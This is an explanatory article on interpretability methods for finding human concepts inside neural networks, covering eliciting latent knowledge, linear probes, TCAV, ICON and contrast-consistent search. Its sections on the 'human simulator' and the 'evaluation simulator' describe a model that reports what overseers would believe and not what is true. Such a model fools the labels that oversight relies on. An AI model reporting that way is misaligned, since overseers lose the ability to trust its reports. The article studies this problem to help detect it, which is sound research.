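# Interpretability methods for finding human concepts inside neural networks

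## The problem of matching a network's concepts to human ones

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. A training procedure called gradient descent, rather than a person, adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs are good. The network learns to represent the world in whatever categories helped produce those outputs. Some of these may match categories people use, like "diamond", "striped" or "true", and others may not. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks, and some look for particular human concepts there.

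The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, illustrates the problem with an imagined vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The vault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A network takes in a camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the system carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too intricate for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the lens, and its predicted video would still look perfect. Yet the network could hardly predict the video so well without representing the tampering somewhere. People want to find out from that internal representation, rather than from the predicted video, whether the diamond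 is really there.

### Ontology identification

In this literature, an ontology is the set of categories a person or network uses to represent the world. Ontology identification means finding how human concepts correspond to a learned model's internal categories.

Christiano and colleagues mostly use "ontology identification" in a narrow sense. They suppose that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables it can observe and computes probabilities for the rest. The people asking it questions reason with a different Bayes net. Ontology identification is then the special case of eliciting latent knowledge where the main difficulty is matching the parts of one net to those of the other. They grant that no real network would be so tidy, but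 defend the assumption as a test case because they would not trust a method in the worst case if it failed on a Bayes net. They were very unsure how much of the wider problem this special case covers, and named 50% and 5% of the remaining difficulty as possibilities.

The broader use of the term is older. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, poses the problem for an imaginary machine with vast computing power whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond can be defined precisely as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition does not help much, because the machine's models of the world are arbitrary programs that predict its sensor readings, and there is no general rule for identifying the carbon atoms such a program represents. If the programmers are lucky enough to discover that the machine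 represents carbon as "type 6" objects, they can count those. But if the machine later switches to a model made of protons and neutrons, there may be no type-6 objects left to count. The term now covers any attempt to match human concepts to what a trained network represents, whether or not it involves a Bayes net.

Christiano and colleagues give a small example of what a successful match would look like. The human has one variable for the diamond's whereabouts, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has no such variable. It has one for each position (x, y, z), and the value of each is whatever occupies that position. To fill in the human variable, one goes through the positions, finds the diamond and looks up which human option its coordinates fall under. Since the predictor deals in probabilities, the lookup becomes a sum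 over the set V of positions inside the vault:

$$P(\text{diamond in vault}) = \sum_{p \in V} P(\text{diamond at } p)$$

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.02 that the diamond is on the pedestal, 0.01 that it is elsewhere in the vault and 0.97 that it is outside. The probability that the diamond is in the vault is then 0.03, however good the video looks. No single item in the predictor represents "in the vault", but a short function that adds the first two probabilities recovers the concept exactly. "Inside a robber's pack" needs a more complex function because the pack moves. The function has to find both the pack and the diamond and check that they are in the same place.

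### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human terms. Training the reporter requires examples with known answers, which people can supply only when they can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine a weak AI operating the vault so clumsily that any tampering is obvious.

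Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator applies functions like the sum above to convert the predictor's variables into human ones. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens to the diamond | What people would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
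|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | "There" | "There" | "There" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a faked picture | "There" | "Gone" | "There" |

People can label only the first two rows with confidence. Both reporters give the same answers there, so the training data don't steer gradient descent toward either one. If people mislabel even a few cases, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

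More ingenious labeling helps only to a limited extent. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the result herself, which would give correct labels in cases where an onlooker would be wrong. But a reporter that searches the human picture of the world more thoroughly than any onlooker would also match her labels, and it would still fail to detect a trick that depends on physics no human knows.

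A preference for simple reporters favors the translator only while the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas the translator needs only the conversions between the predictor's model and the human one. Those conversions can grow longer as the predictor's model gets larger and stranger, while the human model stays the same size, so past some point the simulator can be the simpler of the two.

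Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the environment as a causal diagram and compare an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance is the simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. The proof makes the trainers' task easier by assuming that the agent and developers share the same variables, which removes ontology mismatch. Without that assumption, Friedl and colleagues note, it is hard to say what an honest answer would be when the question concerns something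 with no counterpart in the agent's model.

The impossibility result covers feedback on behaviour. It does not rule out methods that examine how a system arrives at its answers, and the paper suggests interpretability as one source of better feedback.

### How the categories can differ

The difficulty of the translation depends on how the two sets of categories differ. The network's categories may be lower-level, for example if it represents the world as atoms where people think of rigid objects and fluids. The position-by-position vault is a mild case of this. The network's categories may also be higher-level. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-range predictions from alien principles of sociology without referring to the beliefs or preferences of individual people, so nothing in its model obviously corresponds to a question about one person's wishes.

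Some researchers worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the network's structures are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and might not look like abstractions to anyone. They point to large language models, where people could recognise some structures but not many others. They also thought it possible that such models mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet located. Argument alone cannot decide between these possibilities, so experiments are needed.

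Later writers define concepts in ways that allow for a mismatch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts a coherent, reusable unit of information in a network as a concept whether or not people have a name for it, and notes that most interpretability research studies only concepts that people readily understand. People may be able to learn some of the others. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which Schut and colleagues taught a machine's chess concepts to expert players. It also calls for general procedures to translate between human and machine concepts where no existing human concept fits.

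### Interpretability as an attack on the problem

Christiano and colleagues consider interpretability closely related to their own approach. If one neuron represented the diamond's presence, a researcher could look at that neuron instead of using the reporter. But they caution that the neuron might represent "a human thinks there is a diamond". They also warn that when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, researchers can imagine the structure they hoped to find.

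Other authors have been more willing to see particular methods as approaches to this problem. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of alignment researchers, proposed listing the relations a concept must satisfy and searching the model for features that satisfy them. This framework covers both probes that learn from labelled examples and contrast-consistent search, which looks for a representation of truth without labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a "linear ontology translation" that would let a person understand a model's thoughts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites unsupervised probing results as a sign that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

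In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, a method that tests how sensitive a network's classifications are to a concept the user defines by examples. They did not use the term "ontology identification", but they described a similar idea. They treated the network's states as lying in one vector space and human concepts in another, with an interpretation being a function from the first to the second. When that function is linear, they call it "linear interpretability".

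### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. If a layer has 1,000 activations, they give the input's position in a vector space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. An input's score along a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching component of the vector.

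An invented layer with only two numbers is enough to show the idea. Six vault scenes produce these activations:

| Scene | Diamond really there? | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | yes | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | no | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| E | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| F | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. Here, weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 3 classify all six scenes correctly. Neither number is enough on its own, because B has a lower first number than D, and A has a lower second number than E.

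AUROC measures how well a score ranks positives above negatives, without requiring a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative scene in which the positive scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The sum ranks all nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1, and the first number ranks eight correctly, for about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

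Suppose that the first number tracks, with a little noise, whether the diamond is there, and the second tracks how much the picture looks like a diamond. In the six familiar scenes the two numbers tend to rise together, and the probe does better by using both. Then three thieves hold up excellent photographs of the diamond, and the activations are (0, 6), (0, 7) and (0, 8). These sums are higher than those for any real diamond. With A, B and C as the positives and the three thefts as the negatives, the probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0, while the AUROC of the first number alone rises to 1. The probe's direction was wrong even though it fit the familiar labels better and all of those labels were correct.

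A linear probe can detect a concept only if a threshold on some weighted sum of the variables it reads separates the cases where the concept applies from those where it doesn't. "The diamond is in the vault" meets this condition, because it is a weighted sum of the diamond's position variables, with weight 1 for positions inside the walls and 0 for positions outside. "The diamond is in the robber's pack" doesn't meet it. Suppose the diamond and the pack can each be in one of two places. Under any weighted sum, the two cases where they are together have the same total score as the two where they are apart, so no threshold can put both "together" cases above both "apart" cases. A probe could still succeed at a later layer if the network had compared the two positions by then. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do represent concepts as directions.

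Whether researchers find a match also depends heavily on which human category they pick. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so the lower accuracy reflected the researchers' choice of category more than any gap in what the network represented.

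### Three questions for every result

The first question about any result is whether the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) uses a similar standard, under which a network's state "contains" a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps the state onto that model. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) warn in *Probing the Probes* that high accuracy is an unreliable sign that a probe has captured the intended concept, and the thieves' photographs show one way a probe can be accurate without capturing it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues add in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers usually assess concepts one at a time, which leaves it unclear how well a probe separates one concept from another.

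The next question is whether the network uses the concept, since later layers may ignore information that the network carries. Researchers can test this by changing the concept's representation and checking whether the output changes to match. For example, if they lower "diamond present" in a scene with a camera that has not been tampered with, the predicted video should show an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues include a similar condition in their informal criteria for saying that a model "knows" a fact. Some feature of the computation must correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation must be part of the reason the model performs well.

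The last test is whether the direction still follows the human concept on unfamiliar cases. A probe can pass the other two tests and fail this one if it found a representation of how things look to people and the network relies on that representation too. This test separates the direct translator from the human simulator. It is the hardest to carry out because people cannot label the cases that matter most. Experimenters can partly address this by staging cases where they know the answer and keeping those cases out of the probe's training.

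## Experiments with labelled examples: linear probes and TCAV

Board games suit experiments with labelled examples because the experimenters always know the true state of the board. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or any picture of the board, until it could predict legal next moves. They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did this accurately, but linear probes did poorly.

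Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs, so a disc that keeps its colour changes its label every turn. They trained a separate linear probe at each layer and tested it on 1,000 new games.

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
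|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing each tile's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, and a linear probe on an untrained network reached at most 37%.

The linear probes for black and white failed for the same reason that a weighted sum cannot detect whether the diamond is in the robber's pack. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no weighted sum of ownership and turn separates black from white. A linear probe can still recognise empty tiles. One that did so perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc would average about 73% accuracy over a full game, so a score of 75% suggests that the probe detected hardly anything about colour.

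The network's categories suit its task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which found almost the same accuracies, notes that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. They added a multiple of a tile's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. The board does not fully explain the network's behaviour, though. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because a simpler rule is often enough when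 few tiles are empty.

### Human and non-human concepts in AlphaZero

In Othello, the human categories and the network's differed only in viewpoint. Chess has a much richer human vocabulary. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network had to arise without human examples.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) defines each concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written code for scoring features such as king safety. The team wrote 116 more. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and for versions of the network saved during training.

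Probes became able to decode many of the concepts during training. They generally did badly on the raw position and on the untrained network, so they were probably not computing the concepts themselves. After about 32,000 of the million training steps, accuracy began to climb steeply over the network's first ten or so blocks.

AlphaZero's activations only partly matched human concepts. As AlphaZero improved, they predicted Stockfish's "threats" score better at first and then worse. A probe for Stockfish's total score also made some large errors. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead, whereas Stockfish does this in its search code. If so, some of the probe's apparent errors arose because the network represented a somewhat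 different quantity from the one in the label.

The later layers were harder to interpret. When the team split their activations into recurring components without using labels, they could not explain most of the components. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different grandmaster-level network. Human concepts such as control of the centre were decodable with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift toward alien representations. The fall could also mean that the deeper layers discard information once the network has used it to choose a move.

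Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players lack. AlphaZero's search compares many continuations from a position. For each candidate concept, the team found a vector along which positions in the preferred continuation scored at least as high as those in inferior ones. If the plan was to avoid something, the preferred positions instead scored consistently no higher.

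Most of these vectors were of little use, so the team filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could reconstruct those vectors about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

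Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
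|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one concept, a bishop move provoked a small pawn weakness that made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Schut and colleagues admit that a human may not see exactly what the examples of such a concept have in common.

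The study was small, and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. Since all four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, it is hard to tell whether they learned the particular concepts or just started looking for stranger moves. Still, the results are some evidence that people can learn a concept from a network even when they have no word for it.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task with little help from the network's representation. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict those labels. The network had no reason to represent them, so a probe that succeeded had probably memorised them. They defined selectivity as follows:

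$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For example, a probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

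The subtraction does not perfectly isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised network instead of a trained one, so control accuracy also depends partly on the representation. Researchers still use controls and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes might have predicted success merely from a state's position in the text, so one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

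Random labels can expose memorisation, but they cannot expose a probe that reads a real feature which merely tends to accompany the intended concept.

### How TCAV works

TCAV adds a measure of influence to the probe and handles one concept at a time. Kim and colleagues don't expect anyone to write down the whole function from the network's space to the space of human concepts, and they accept that this function will miss some concepts and represent others imperfectly.

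To study the concept "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped examples. The pictures need not come from the network's training data. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to find that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tried.

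Next, the analyst calculates how a small step along the CAV would change the network's score for a class such as "zebra". If $a$ is the list of activations for image $x$, $v$ is the CAV, and $h$ is the class score as a function of the activations, the sensitivity is the directional derivative:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations, and for one zebra photograph the gradient is (2, −1). The zebra score then rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, at least for small changes. If the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is

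$$2 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

A step of 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.004. The sensitivity is positive, so this photograph counts toward the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Counting only signs makes the score easy to read but discards the size of each effect. If the sensitivity were 0.001 in those 80 photographs and −5 in the other 20, the score would still be 0.8, although the average sensitivity would be about −1. A score of 1 means only that the sensitivity is positive for every image, however small it is. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes size. Even then, a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, so the analyst can't learn from it what would happen if the stripes disappeared.

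Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random pictures. They then test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, using a two-sided t-test with a threshold tightened to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test ruled it out.

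A CAV can pass this test and still capture more than its label suggests. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes. The CAV apparently reflected the clothes in the pictures of CEOs.

### Tests of TCAV

For most networks, nobody knows which concepts the output depends on, so Kim and colleagues built a case where they could estimate this. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different proportion of wrong captions, and then tested them on pictures without captions. A network that relied on the captions should do much worse on this test than one that relied on the pictures.

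The TCAV scores matched this approximate ground truth closely. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture concept had the higher score. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score and the accuracy on pictures without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. This was an easy case, though, because the experimenters could separate the two concepts cleanly.

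Fifty online workers tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, on the same networks. They looked at pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. No workers interpreted TCAV scores, so the experiment didn't measure how well people understand TCAV.

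Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4. At level 4, the concepts doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, the results sometimes diverged from doctors' rules. For example, one kind of aneurysm had a fairly high score even though it indicates a higher grade. This fit a known error, in which the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight. The network apparently had a direction corresponding to the doctors' concept but connected it to the diagnosis differently than doctors do.

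### Layers, entanglement and negative examples

Later work found cases where the scores mislead. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, first asked whether CAVs for the same concept at different layers mean the same thing. Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ at those layers have the same effect only if, for all activations $a$ at the earlier layer,

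$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

Nicolson and colleagues proved that this can hold only if $f$ is the sum of a linear part, a constant and a function that repeats whenever the activations move by $v_1$. A real network is unlikely to have that form.

TCAV results can differ greatly between layers. The Elements dataset contains simple shapes with controlled colours and textures. In one network, the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probes could decode shape with over 93% accuracy at every layer. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement), average agreement across layers was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Even splits were rare, but 23% of concept–class pairs for Elements and 14% for the photograph network scored 0.5 or lower.

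Nicolson and colleagues then studied entanglement, where one CAV also encodes another concept. They trained a network on images in which only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, yet "red" also got a high TCAV score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. The CAV for "red" had become similar to the one for "triangle". In a comparison network whose training images combined colours and shapes freely, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. Even ordinary colour CAVs encoded more than their labels, because the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green".

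The choice of negative examples also affects what a CAV captures. In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, CAVs for medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy when the negative examples were random skin images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when Nicolson and colleagues used images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. CAVs for incidental features, such as rulers and dark corners, reached 80–90%, so the concepts doctors most wanted to check were the hardest to detect.

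"Explaining Explainability" recommends training CAVs at several layers and comparing the CAVs of related concepts. For example, the CAVs for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should not be close. Analysts should also check whether a CAV depends on where in the image the concept appears, because a "striped" CAV can represent "striped on the left" if the examples all have stripes there. These checks can show that a score may be unreliable, but they do not separate entangled concepts.

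### Accounting for correlated concepts

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trace many of these failures to scoring concepts one at a time. If a network relies on a patient's sex, and sex correlates with income in the data used to examine the network, a probe may make income look important too.

The ICON method analyses all the supplied concepts and the outcome together to divide up the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much they differ from input to input. It first combines the concepts and the outcome into components that do not overlap. It then assigns each component's variance back to the original concepts, giving any shared part to the strongest contributor. Finally, it reports how much variance remains unexplained.

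Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images where they could calculate each concept's true importance. They measured error on a scale from 0 (exact recovery) to 1 (complete disagreement). At two internal layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the network's final output, an ordinary regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15. As irrelevant concepts became more correlated with relevant ones, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance that ICON assigned to them barely changed.

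They also trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never contained a particular microscope artifact, so the network could not have learned to use the artifact as a sign of cancer. They then examined the network with images in which the artifact often appeared alongside melanoma. ICON assigned the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%, depending on how strongly the artifact and melanoma were correlated in the test images. When the team trained other networks on images where the artifact did signal melanoma, ICON's figure at the output rose to as much as 43%.

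Because of its rule for shared variance, ICON could credit the stronger of two overlapping concepts when the network relies on the weaker one. ICON is also linear, so a large unexplained share could mean either that the analyst's list lacks an important concept or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a non-linear way. But the unexplained share estimates how much of a layer the supplied human concepts fail to capture, which a TCAV score cannot do. For example, "striped" could have a TCAV score of 1 for zebras even if most of the layer's variance corresponds to nothing on the analyst's list.

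## Searching without labels: contrast-consistent search

Linear probes, TCAV and ICON all start from examples that people have labelled. People can't reliably label cases like the theft hidden by a faked picture, and a probe trained only on the cases they can judge may be a human simulator.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a language model's representation of truth without relying on labels or the model's own answers. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to produce text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to satisfy this constraint.

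### How CCS works

CCS begins with contrast pairs, in which the same question is given opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs both versions through the language model and records the activations at the end of each.

The two versions differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, then does the same for the "No" versions. After this normalisation, the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

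A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, by squeezing its weighted sum into the range between 0 and 1. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" version, the loss for the pair is

$$L = \underbrace{[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
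|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe that always gives 0.5, so the confidence term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Gradient descent adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average loss. To answer a question, the researcher averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. For the first row, this gives a probability of 0.85 that the answer is "Yes".

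The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can sort answers into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires some labels. They also described a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall into different groups, exactly one is true, so the claim that both are true must be false. The group that contains this combined claim is therefore the false one, provided that the model can evaluate combined claims.

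### Accuracy and misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, whose tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with the models' direct answers, which they calibrated so that each of the two possible answers came up half the time. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

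CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the calibrated answers, and was about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The change in accuracy varied a lot between models. For T5, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%, while for RoBERTa it fell from 64.3% to 62.1%. A probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%, so CCS missed much of what was decodable.

To test whether CCS could succeed when a model's output was wrong, the team put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is limited evidence because most of the other models' answers hardly changed, and a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have just confused UnifiedQA. CCS also kept its accuracy only on activations from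 the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. On activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Another test gives better evidence that CCS does more than copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of a prompt about a review, where the final output of the model DeBERTa should contain little information about the answer. Predictions from that output were 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7%.

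CCS probes also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets. However, a simpler method did almost as well as CCS without using the consistency rule. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most, and averaged 70.1%. This raised the question of whether the consistency rule was responsible for CCS's results.

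### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

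$$\text{consistency} = [h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$$

$$\text{confidence} = \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0, \text{ because either } h \text{ or } 1 - h \text{ is } 0$$

A probe that outputs "Yes" for every question with an even number of letters and "No" for all others has as low a loss as a perfect truth probe.

A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. Replacing each probability $p$ with $1 - p$ for any set of questions flips the answers to those questions without changing the loss. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The theorem requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form favours probabilities near 0 over those near 1.

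The theorems do not show that CCS will find such features in practice. They cover every possible assignment of probabilities to questions, whereas CCS uses a linear probe on a particular model's activations. The model may have no direction for "even number of letters", and even if it has one, training may settle on another. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds.

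The first experiment used prompts that asked about the sentiment of film reviews, with "Banana" added at random to the end of half of them and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, CCS did no better than chance at judging sentiment. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe trained with labels could still read the sentiment, so the information was still present.

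It may seem odd that CCS can find these words at all, since both versions of a pair end in the same one. A direction for "Banana" alone would give the two versions the same score. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that the model may also represent combinations of features, such as "Banana" together with "positive". Suppose the scores along some direction are as follows:

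| Prompt ends in | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Shed | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 |

Normalisation subtracts the column averages, 2 and −2. Each pair then has opposite scores, as CCS requires, but the direction tracks only the random word.

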